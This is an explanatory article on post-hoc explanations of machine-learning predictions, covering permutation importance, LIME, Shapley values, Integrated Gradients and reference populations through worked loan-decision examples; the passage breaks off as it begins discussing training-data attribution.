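# Post-hoc explanations of machine-learning predictions: feature attribution and the justification of individual decisions

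## Explaining a model in general and explaining one output

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after training by a separate procedure that doesn't change the model. Most of these procedures give each input a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. The research field is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and it exists because many accurate models are too large for anyone to follow. Developers are the heaviest users of these explanations. According to a textbook chapter, *Explainability*, they mostly want to find out why a model goes wrong, for example why a hiring tool rejects women. Decision subjects, the people a model helps to make decisions about, also ask for explanations, but they often want something quite different.

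### From past cases to a decision

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay starts from training data, the records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs (also called features), such as income, existing debts and any past bankruptcy, and an outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of mathematical functions for one whose predictions come close to the recorded outcomes, and that function is the model. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, describes this formally. Given n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and outcomes, the algorithm looks for the function f with the smallest average loss, where the loss measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the true outcome yᵢ.

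Nobody writes a machine-learning model's rules by hand, and it may be impossible to understand the model by reading them afterwards. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used health records of 14,407 people to build a model of the risk of death. The model adds up the outputs of 6,765 small decision trees, each a short branching series of questions about the person. That sum is hard to follow, even though any one tree is easy.

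For a new applicant, the bank's model returns a score, such as an estimated 12% chance of default. The bank refuses applicants who score above a cut-off that someone at the bank has chosen, perhaps 10%. If the cut-off were 15%, the same applicant would get the loan. An explanation of the score covers how the model got from the inputs to 12% but leaves out the cut-off, although the refusal depended on both.

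### What the applicant may be asking

When the applicant asks the bank why it refused her, she may want to know which entries in her file pushed the score up. If she suspects a pattern, she may want to know how the model treats people in general, or people like her. If she only wants the loan, the useful answer is a counterfactual explanation, which tells her what would have changed the result. She may also think the prediction is wrong because she would have repaid. Or she may accept the prediction and still ask whether refusing her on such grounds is fair and legal.

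These questions have separate answers. A bankruptcy may have raised her score even though she would have repaid every cent, and the bank may still be legally allowed to count it. An answer to one question can also be mistaken for an answer to another. In Watson's hypothetical example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease, though he has no symptoms of it. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor ask why the model made this diagnosis. The software company replies that they should accept it because the model is very accurate. The model may be accurate, but that only tells Jack how often it is right about patients in general, when he asked what led to his own diagnosis.

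Watson thinks that explanation methods of this kind all address the question of why the model predicted this outcome rather than some alternative for this input. "Why was I refused rather than approved?" and "Why was my risk 12% rather than 11%?" can have different answers, because an input that raised the score by one point may not have affected which side of the cut-off it fell on. For Watson, a good answer names inputs whose actual values were enough to produce the output, and which would have changed the output if they had taken certain other values.

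The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts a system's builders, who ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, with the people it makes decisions about, who ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, adds the person who needs to know how a decision came about to challenge it.

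All of this holds for simple models too. *Explainability* takes a scorecard for predicting re-arrest that would fit on an index card and applies it to a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour. She scores one point, which is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts that the police will not arrest her again. One could explain this prediction by saying that she is over 24 and has fewer than five prior arrests, that her sex and race played no part, or that the prediction would have been the opposite if she had been 23 or if she had had 11 prior arrests. Each answer is correct and none replaces the others, even though every rule is visible.

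The main division among explanations is between global and local ones. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves across a whole population of inputs, while a *local explanation* accounts for the model's output on one input. Both can be accurate and still seem to contradict each other, as a simple numerical example can show.

### Shuffling one input

One of the most common global methods is permutation importance. An analyst runs the model on a set of people and records the outputs, then shuffles one input, such as income, so that each person receives the income of someone picked at random while every other input stays the same. The more the outputs change when the model is run again, the more it depends on income. The analyst can do this without access to the model's internal workings.

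Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 have a past bankruptcy and 300 have a low income. Low income is as common among the bankrupt as among everyone else, so 30% of the 20, or 6 people, have both. The bank's model refuses anyone who has either, which makes 20 + 300 − 6 = 314 refusals and 686 approvals.

The first feature to shuffle is income. Decisions for the 20 bankrupt applicants stay the same, because the model refuses them at any income. Of the other 980, 294 have a low income and 686 have a high one. Each of the 294 has a 70% chance of drawing a high income, so about 206 refusals become approvals. Each of the 686 has a 30% chance of drawing a low income, so about 206 approvals become refusals. In total, about 412 of the 1,000 decisions change, or 41%.

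Shuffling bankruptcy instead, with income restored, cannot change the decision for any of the 300 people on low incomes. Of the remaining 700, 14 have a bankruptcy, and each has a 98% chance of losing it in the shuffle, so just under 14 refusals become approvals. The other 686 each have a 2% chance of gaining one, so just under 14 approvals become refusals. In total, about 27 decisions change, or 2.7%. By this measure, income is fifteen times as important as bankruptcy.

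One of the 14 was a woman with a high income and a bankruptcy on her file. The bank refused her only because of the bankruptcy, and would have refused her at any income.

There is no contradiction here, since the 2.7% is an average over people for whom bankruptcy plays very different parts. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define the measure in a way that makes this plain. For one person, the influence of an input is the probability that replacing it with a random value changes that person's result; they call the input "pivotal" when this happens. The average of those probabilities over everybody is the global figure. In the bank's case there are four kinds of applicant:

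| Applicants | Number | Decision | Chance that a random income changes it | Chance that a random bankruptcy entry changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no bankruptcy | 686 | approved | 30% | 2% |
| Low income, no bankruptcy | 294 | refused | 70% | 0% |
| High income, bankruptcy | 14 | refused | 0% | 98% |
| Low income, bankruptcy | 6 | refused | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over everyone in the table, the last two columns come to 41% and 2.7%, but no row looks much like that average. For the six people in the bottom row, neither input is pivotal, because each was sufficient for refusal without the other. Changing one input at a time therefore leaves the refusal in place, even though the inputs clearly had something to do with it. Datta and colleagues address this by measuring the influence of sets of inputs as well as single ones, which leads to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory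 for dividing credit among contributors.

### What the usual version measures

Counting changed decisions is the easiest form of the method to follow, but the standard form measures lost accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace it to 2001 work on random forests (large collections of decision trees). They define it as the model's expected loss with the input scrambled, divided by its expected loss with the input intact. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss is unchanged, which they describe as no reliance on the input.

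The two forms can give very different results. Suppose that in the bank's case everyone on a low income would default and everyone on a high income would repay, bankrupt or not. The model's only mistakes are then its refusals of the 14 bankrupt people with high incomes. Shuffling the bankruptcy column assigns the bankruptcies to different people, but about 14 of those people still have high incomes, so the model still makes about 14 mistakes and the ratio is about 1. Judged by accuracy, the model does not rely on bankruptcy, yet bankruptcy is the sole reason for 14 mistaken refusals. A developer deciding which data are worth collecting might reasonably use the ratio, but it would badly mislead someone investigating complaints.

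The example also assumed that the two inputs were independent, and real inputs seldom are. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies machine learning to a problem in topology, uses permutation importance but warns that it can understate the importance of correlated inputs. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, scrambling one does little harm because the model can still use the other. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points to the opposite error. Scrambling one of two correlated inputs also breaks the pairing between them, and a model that uses both together may lose accuracy from the mismatch alone. An input can then have a high importance score even though it adds almost nothing to the information in the other. The score for a correlated input may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the particular model combines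 the inputs.

### Other global summaries

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes an input's importance from its *effect*, which is how the prediction changes as the input changes. Effects are usually shown with a partial dependence plot, which gives the model's average output when the input is set to the same value for everyone, and repeats this for other values. If the bank's model treated all 1,000 applicants as bankrupt, it would refuse 100% of them, and if it treated none as bankrupt, it would refuse 30%. Bankruptcy therefore has a large effect, but its importance is only 2.7% because it is rare.

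*Effector* (2024), which describes a software package for these plots, warns that the average curve can mislead when inputs interact. Here the 70-point gap doesn't match the effect on any individual, because a bankruptcy makes no difference for the 300 people on low incomes and a 100-point difference for the other 700.

A third kind of summary is the global surrogate, a simple model (such as a small decision tree) trained to reproduce the outputs of the complex one, so that people can read the simple model instead. A surrogate for the bank's model might be the single rule "refuse if income is low". It agrees with the original on 986 of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about the other 14, who were refused because of bankruptcy. *Explainability* warns that even a close fit does not guarantee a correct explanation, and that a surrogate may use an input, such as sex, that the original model never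 used.

These summaries are still useful. A regulator who wants to know how a lender treats 1,000 people cannot read 1,000 separate explanations, and *Effector* lists auditing, debugging and scientific inference among the tasks that require a view of the whole model. It is a mistake, though, to use such a summary to explain the decision about one person.

### Errors in both directions

With real data, it is easy to mistake an input's importance in general for its importance in one case, because the software routinely produces a bar chart that ranks the inputs. To show what such a chart leaves out, Lundberg and colleagues computed a local explanation for every person in their mortality model and plotted the results as a row of dots for each input, with one dot per person. Many of the medical tests had long tails, with small contributions for nearly everybody and very large ones for a few.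 They argue that a single number for each input mixes up how large an effect is with how many people it affects, and that an input near the bottom of the global ranking can be extremely important for particular individuals. The tails all ran towards higher risk, and they write that there are "many ways to die abnormally early" and few ways to live abnormally long.

People can also wrongly generalise from one decision to the whole model. The bankrupt applicant with a high income learns, correctly, that her income had no influence on the result. If she concludes that the bank's model ignores income, she is wrong, because income is its most important input. If she tells her friends that the bank turns people down over bankruptcies, she describes her own case accurately, but 294 of the 314 people it refused have never been bankrupt. An auditor who generalises from a handful of files runs the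 same risk, and those files may not include any example of a rare pattern.

The same input value can contribute differently to two predictions. Many people in the mortality data had a recorded systolic blood pressure of 180, and Lundberg and colleagues found that this reading raised predicted risk more when it occurred early in life than when it occurred late. A patient who learns how much a reading of 180 added to her own predicted risk therefore learns little about how much the same reading added to her father's.

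### Explanations for groups

An explanation can also cover a group of similar cases. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, suggests understanding single cases first, then clusters of similar cases, and then larger parts of the model. An explanation of a cluster is called a *cohort explanation*. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat it as a trade-off between brevity and fit, because a single explanation for the whole population fits many people badly, while nobody can take in thousands of individual ones.

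Their illustration is a made-up model that predicts a disease from age and from the share of relatives who have had it. The less an input would have to change to flip the prediction, the more important it is. Age is more important on average, but the results differ across three groups of patients. For young patients with a strong family history, both inputs matter. For young and middle-aged patients with little family history, only age matters. For old patients, neither matters, because no small change would alter the prediction.

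To find such groups automatically, Meng and colleagues minimise the average squared distance between each person's own explanation and their group's explanation, plus a penalty for having too many groups. If the penalty is high enough, everyone ends up in one group, which gives the global explanation. The result is a set of local explanations when there are as many groups as people.

In the bank's case, the obvious way to group applicants is by whether they have a bankruptcy. For the 980 without one, replacing income with a random value changes 42% of decisions, and replacing the bankruptcy entry changes 1.4%. For the 20 with one, replacing income changes no decisions, and replacing the bankruptcy entry changes 69%. The 69% figure is far closer to the truth about the woman with the high income than the overall figure of 2.7%, but it is still wrong for the six people in her group with low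 incomes, for whom the correct figure is zero. Grouping reduces the error of averaging but removes it only when everyone in a group is alike in the respects that matter.

The 69% also depends on drawing the random bankruptcy entries from all 1,000 applicants, 98% of whom have a clean record. If the entries had come only from the 20 people in the group, each replacement would have been another bankruptcy, no decision would have changed, and the importance of bankruptcy among the bankrupt would have been zero. Both figures are correct, but the first compares these people with applicants at large and the second compares them with each other. Meng and colleagues deliberately recompute explanations from within each group so that the model's behaviour elsewhere does not affect them. The set of inputs a method compares a case against is its *reference population*, and readers cannot interpret an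 importance figure without knowing what that population was.

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) proposes another way to connect explanations of the whole model with explanations of single outputs. Its algorithm explains each case separately, but all the explanations are consistent with one decision tree that approximates the whole model. Two applicants therefore cannot receive explanations that presuppose different models, even if the tree is too large to write out in full.

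### A correct explanation of a wrong rule

Suppose the bank correctly tells the woman that it refused her because of her bankruptcy, that her income played no part, and that the model refuses everyone with a bankruptcy. She may well ask why a bankruptcy should count against someone who earns what she does.

The table doesn't show whether the rule is sensible. Its figures depend only on the model and the mix of applicants, so they would be the same whether all 14 bankrupt people with high incomes would repay or all 14 would default. An explanation of how the inputs led to the output can't distinguish a sensible rule from a foolish one, because it doesn't include the facts that would make the rule sensible or foolish. The model's accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different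 inputs, so the bank might have had another model, about as good, that didn't use bankruptcy.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish describing a model's rules from explaining why the rules are what they are. They argue that people usually get from the first to the second by intuition. For example, people hear that income counted, find this reasonable, and conclude that the decision was sound. Intuition can identify obviously good and obviously bad rules, but it helps little with statistical patterns that are merely strange, and much of the point of machine learning is to find patterns that people would not have thought of. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that decision subjects also need the system's rationale, which is key to judging whether the system is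 legitimate and which explanation methods do not usually cover. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further and argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than seeing how the algorithm works. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) describes the difference in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of a decision whether or not they produced it.

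Watson retells a case in which researchers trained a model to help sort pneumonia patients by urgency. The model predicted better than its competitors, but inspection showed that it assigned a low risk of death to patients who also had asthma, a combination doctors know to be dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. An explanation that asthma had lowered a patient's risk score would have been accurate, but a hospital that relied on the score to decide whom to treat first would have made some of its most endangered patients wait.

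## How a prediction is divided among its inputs

To tell an applicant which inputs led to her refusal, a bank has to turn its model's behaviour into a number for each input. A *feature attribution* is a set of such numbers for one output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six methods then in use all explain an output as a starting value, φ₀, plus a score, φᵢ, for each input. The sum equals or approximates the model's output. The methods calculate the scores differently and can give different scores for the same decision.

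A small model shows why. Suppose a second bank refuses an applicant (output 1) only if she has a low income and has also missed a payment, and approves everyone else (output 0). Half of its applicants have a low income, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent, so it refuses a quarter of them. One of the people it refuses asks how much each input contributed. Neither her low income nor her missed payment would have led to a refusal alone, so there is no obvious way to divide the refusal between them.

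### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. It works with any model because it only requires running the model on new inputs.

LIME first describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies, picking at random how many parts to keep and which ones, and runs the model on each copy. Every copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The explanation consists of the coefficients of a linear function, which LIME fits to the model's outputs by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. The function uses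 at most K parts so that a person can read it.

In the bank's case, removing the applicant's low income could mean replacing it with a high one, and removing her missed payment could mean replacing it with a clean record. There are then four possible copies, and the model refuses only the unaltered one. Suppose the sample contains each copy equally often and D² is the number of inputs changed. A copy with one change then has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), a copy with two changes has weight w², and the best-fitting linear function gives each input a coefficient of 1/(1 + w). This coefficient is 0.56 when σ = 2, 0.73 when σ = 1, and 0.98 when σ = 0.5.

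Only the kernel width σ changes each time, while the model, the applicant and the copies stay the same. With a wide kernel, the coefficients describe the model across all four combinations of inputs. With a narrow one, they describe what happens when a single input changes, which for this applicant turns a refusal into an approval. Neither width is the correct one, so anyone who reports the coefficients also has to report σ.

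To show how LIME can help developers, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen in training. For one message, however, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer could not have seen from the accuracy figure that the classifier had learned this quirk of the collection.

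The method was also fairly fast. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, although explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", for instance, no list of present and absent patches can explain the label. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear function will fit it well, so they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

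They also describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More samples would reduce the noise but would not settle which kernel width to use. The three coefficients above differ even though the example has no random noise.

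### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. Each person gets the average of what they would add by joining, across every order in which the group could have formed. In a feature attribution, the inputs take the place of the people.

The calculation needs a *value function*, v(S), which is the model's output given only the inputs in the set S. Most models cannot run with inputs missing. One early approach trained a new model for every set of inputs, but the usual approach keeps the original model, fills the gaps with values from the reference population, and averages the outputs.

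For the refused applicant there are four sets to consider. With no inputs, the average output is the share of all applicants the bank refuses, so v(∅) = 0.25. If the model has only her low income, it refuses whenever the filled-in payment record contains a missed payment, which happens half the time, so v(income) = 0.5. By the same reasoning, v(payment) = 0.5. With both inputs the model refuses her, so v(both) = 1. The inputs can join in two orders:

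| Order | Added by low income | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Payment first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Each input receives 0.375. The two scores sum to 0.75, the difference between her output of 1 and the average output of 0.25, so they account for how her result differs from the average applicant's. They do not measure the effect of changing an input. If her income had been high, the output would have fallen from 1 to 0, not by 0.375.

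For n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds to S. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining last.

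### What the uniqueness theorem proves

The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. It concerns four properties that seem reasonable for any fair division, where N stands for the set of all inputs:

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) | The scores add up to the difference between this output and the starting value. |
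| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ | Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same score. |
| Null player | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 | An input that never adds anything gets zero. |
| Linearity | φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) | If a bank averages the outputs of two models, the scores are averages too. |

The theorem is that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and the bank's case is small enough to show how it works. Subtracting the starting value of 0.25 from v leaves the sum of three pieces. The first adds 0.25 when the model has the applicant's income, the second adds 0.25 when it has her payment record, and the third adds 0.25 only when it has both.

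Income receives all of the income piece, and payment all of the payment piece, because of the null-player property and completeness. The two inputs split the joint piece equally, 0.125 each, because of symmetry and completeness. Each input's total is the sum of its shares, 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, because of linearity. Any value function breaks down into pieces like these in exactly one way, so only one attribution satisfies all four properties.

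All of this assumes that someone has already chosen a value function. Lundberg and Lee prove a similar theorem directly for explanations of models, using a property they call *consistency*, which requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set. Their theorem also holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must decide what it means for an input to be missing, and therefore which quantity to divide, before applying it.

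One can also question the list of properties. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every set S the same weight. If a model refuses only people who have three particular characteristics, and we compare a refused person with someone who has none of them, the Shapley value gives each characteristic 1/3. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/4, so its scores add up to only 3/4 of the output. Someone who only wants to rank the inputs may not mind, but a bank that adds up the scores to account for a risk estimate will need completeness.

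### Changing the reference population

The 0.375 depends on who the other applicants are. Here is the same calculation for the same applicant and the same model, with four different reference populations:

| Reference population | v(∅) | v(income) | v(payment) | Score for low income | Score for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% low income, 50% missed payment | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
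| 90% low income, 10% missed payment | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.855 |
| One person with low income, clean record | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One person with high income, clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row might describe a branch in a poor district, where the two characteristics are again independent. Almost everyone there has a low income, so this applicant's low income barely distinguishes her. It adds 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if it comes first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.055. The missed payment adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, for an average of 0.855. These scores attribute the refusal almost entirely to the missed payment, although the bank's rule still requires both characteristics.

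Every row is correct. The first shows how she differs from applicants at large, the second how she differs from her neighbours, and the third how she differs from somebody with the same income who has kept up with payments. If she asks why the bank refused her when it approved other people, the natural comparison is with those it approved, which also gives 0.5 to each input. A bank that did not want to discuss income could use the second row, and its figures would still be correct. She could not tell from the scores alone that the bank had chosen the comparison for that reason.

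The inputs in the example are independent, which avoids a further choice between value functions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ones. One fills gaps with values from the whole population, and the other uses only values from people who match the inputs already present. The two can give different scores when inputs are correlated.

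### Computing Shapley values for real models

Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to Shapley values in which the value of a set of inputs is the model's expected output given those inputs. Exact calculation is difficult because the number of sets doubles with each new input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit model with 14 inputs and a reference population of 1,000 records. Explaining one applicant's score by going through every set would take 2¹⁴ × 1,000, or about 16 million, runs of the model. They consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, except for models with a special structure.

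The most direct shortcut is to sample random orders. For each order, the software adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. It then averages each input's changes over all the sampled orders. The estimates are right on average, and using four times as many orders halves the typical error. Researchers, including Datta and colleagues in their work on input influence, were using this method before 2017.

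KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression. Like LIME, it runs the model on altered copies and fits a linear function to the outputs, but it uses weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the n inputs gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. Copies that keep none or all of the inputs have infinite weight, so the fitted function must match the model exactly on both.

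In the bank's case, matching the model on those two copies fixes φ₀ at 0.25 and makes the two scores sum to 0.75. A score of 0.25 would fit each of the two remaining copies perfectly, but the scores would then sum to only 0.5, so the best compromise is 0.375 for each input. LIME's weights are heuristic and come with no such guarantee. In the earlier example with σ = 1, the fitted function gives 0.93 for the applicant herself, while the model gives 1.

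Exact calculation is possible for models made of decision trees. Lundberg and colleagues developed the TreeSHAP algorithm for models like their mortality model. It relies on each tree containing only a limited number of tests. Its running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) on a tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that product is about 2.3 million, regardless of the number of inputs.

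"Exact" scores have no sampling error, but they still depend on the value function and may reveal little about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are uninformative, in a technical sense, about decision trees of unrestricted size, though they are informative about shallow ones.

For a linear model with independent inputs, no algorithm is necessary, because an input's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each extra $1,000 of debt adds 2 points to the risk score, and she owes $10,000 when the average is $6,000, her debt contributes 8 points. Attribution methods tend to agree on models this simple, but they give different results when inputs interact, as in the second bank's rule, or when an input's effect levels off.

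### Gradients

Neural networks allow an approach that needs much less computation. The software that trains a network can also compute its *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every input, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

But an input can be decisive even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a small network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same problem arises with the second bank's model. If it counts any income below $20,000 as low and the applicant earns $15,000, another dollar would not change the output,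 so her income gets a score of zero.

Their solution, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradient over a whole journey instead of measuring it only at the end. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In words, it is the distance the input has moved, multiplied by the average gradient along the way. For the tiny network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at between 20 and 300 points.

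Integrated Gradients is complete because the small changes along the line add up to the total change in the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially desirable when people use the model's output as a number, for example to set an insurance premium. The method is also linear, gives a score of zero to an input the model ignores, and gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

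The baseline serves the same purpose as the reference population. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, a pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline always scores zero, even if the model relies on its being black. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. Another variant, Expected Gradients, averages the scores over many baselines taken from the data.

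### Two answers with the same properties

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). A lender might use such a rule to limit a loan to the lesser of what the borrower's income supports and what her collateral is worth. If her income supports $100,000 and her collateral is worth $300,000, the limit is $100,000.

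Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the income figure is always smaller, so only a change in income would alter the limit. Integrated Gradients therefore gives income all the credit. Shapley values give each input half, because whichever input is added first contributes nothing while the other is still zero, and whichever is added second contributes the full $100,000.

Both answers seem defensible. A borrower who wants a larger loan should know that income is the constraint, but without collateral she would get no loan at all. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Symmetry doesn't decide between them, because for Integrated Gradients it applies only to inputs with equal values, and here the values are 1 and 3.

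*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows how Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are related. Integrated Gradients follows one path from the baseline to the case, changing all the inputs together. The Shapley value for a single baseline averages over n! paths, one for each order of the inputs, and each path changes one input at a time. The paper also states a theorem, for smooth functions, about methods that are complete and linear, give zero to inputs that don't affect the output, and never give a negative score when the output can only rise on the way from the baseline to the case. Every such method is an average over paths on which no input reverses direction. There are infinitely many such averages, so these properties alone don't determine a single method.

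The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only path method that respects symmetry, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by adding requirements, and they offer four such lists of axioms. In one version, they consider only methods that use a single path along which each input moves in only one direction. They also require that the scores not depend on the units, so measuring income in cents instead of dollars does not change them. Each list is a sound argument for Integrated Gradients for a reader who accepts all of it, but someone who prefers Shapley values can reject the restriction to a single path.

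### Scores for pairs of inputs

A list with one score per input can also hide how the inputs work together. For example, a stricter bank might refuse anyone who has *either* a low income or a missed payment. If the reference is a person with a high income and a clean record, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Each input also gets 0.5 at the second bank with this reference, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The scores are identical, but the applicant needed to change both inputs to get a loan from the stricter bank and only one to get it from the second.

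Interaction-aware methods add a score for each pair. The best-known extension of the Shapley value is the Shapley-Taylor index. For a model with two inputs, the score for the pair is

v(both) − v(income) − v(payment) + v(∅),

and each single score is what that input adds on its own. The second bank's refusal then has scores of 0 for income, 0 for payment and 1 for the pair, which shows that only the combination mattered. The stricter bank's has 1, 1 and −1, where the −1 corrects for counting the same refusal twice. With the original reference population, the second bank's scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, the three pieces from the proof of uniqueness.

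Integrated Hessians does something similar for neural networks, using second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another changes. It needs roughly the square of the number of steps that Integrated Gradients takes. Including pairs also gives the reader more numbers to interpret. The credit model's 14 inputs form 91 pairs, so a full explanation contains 105 numbers instead of 14 and still leaves out combinations of three or more inputs.

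### Reporting the choices

The main methods still come from the 2016 and 2017 papers, while newer work has paid more attention to their assumptions. Sarpong and Commey, whose survey covers research up to the end of 2024 and one later paper, classify attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered copies, and the *conservation rule*. The last applies to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

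They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. A study should state:

- the model and the exact output it explains;
- what counts as an input, and how the study groups and displays the inputs;
- the reference population or baseline;
- the value function or the distribution of altered copies;
- the path or the sampling scheme;
- which mathematical properties the method has;
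- the approximation error, with the number of samples and random seeds;
- whether the scores change when someone randomises the model or its training data;
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- the known failures that might apply.

For a loan, the first item specifies whether the scores explain the estimated risk or the refusal itself. In the credit example, the output is the probability of default, the method is TreeSHAP, and the reference population is 1,000 records from the training data. The example also includes the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio, which is 0.71, and a warning that the scores understate the joint effect of these two features.

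Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. With these details, another analyst could reproduce a score such as the 0.055 for low income and see that it came from a population in which nine people in ten had a low income. The analyst would still have to judge whether that population was a sensible comparison for the person asking. Even the training data in the credit example may be a poor choice for a refused applicant. If the records are of past borrowers, the scores compare her only with people who were given a loan.

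## How a prediction is traced to training examples

Feature attributions treat the model as fixed, but a model depends on the examples it was trained on. A *training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to one output. If a bank's model was trained on the records of past borrowers, the bank can also answer "Why was I refused?" by pointing to the borrowers whose records made the applicant look risky.

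### Removing one record

The ideal measure is the *leave-one-out* effect. The bank removes one past borrower from its records, retrains the model, and measures how much the applicant's score changes.

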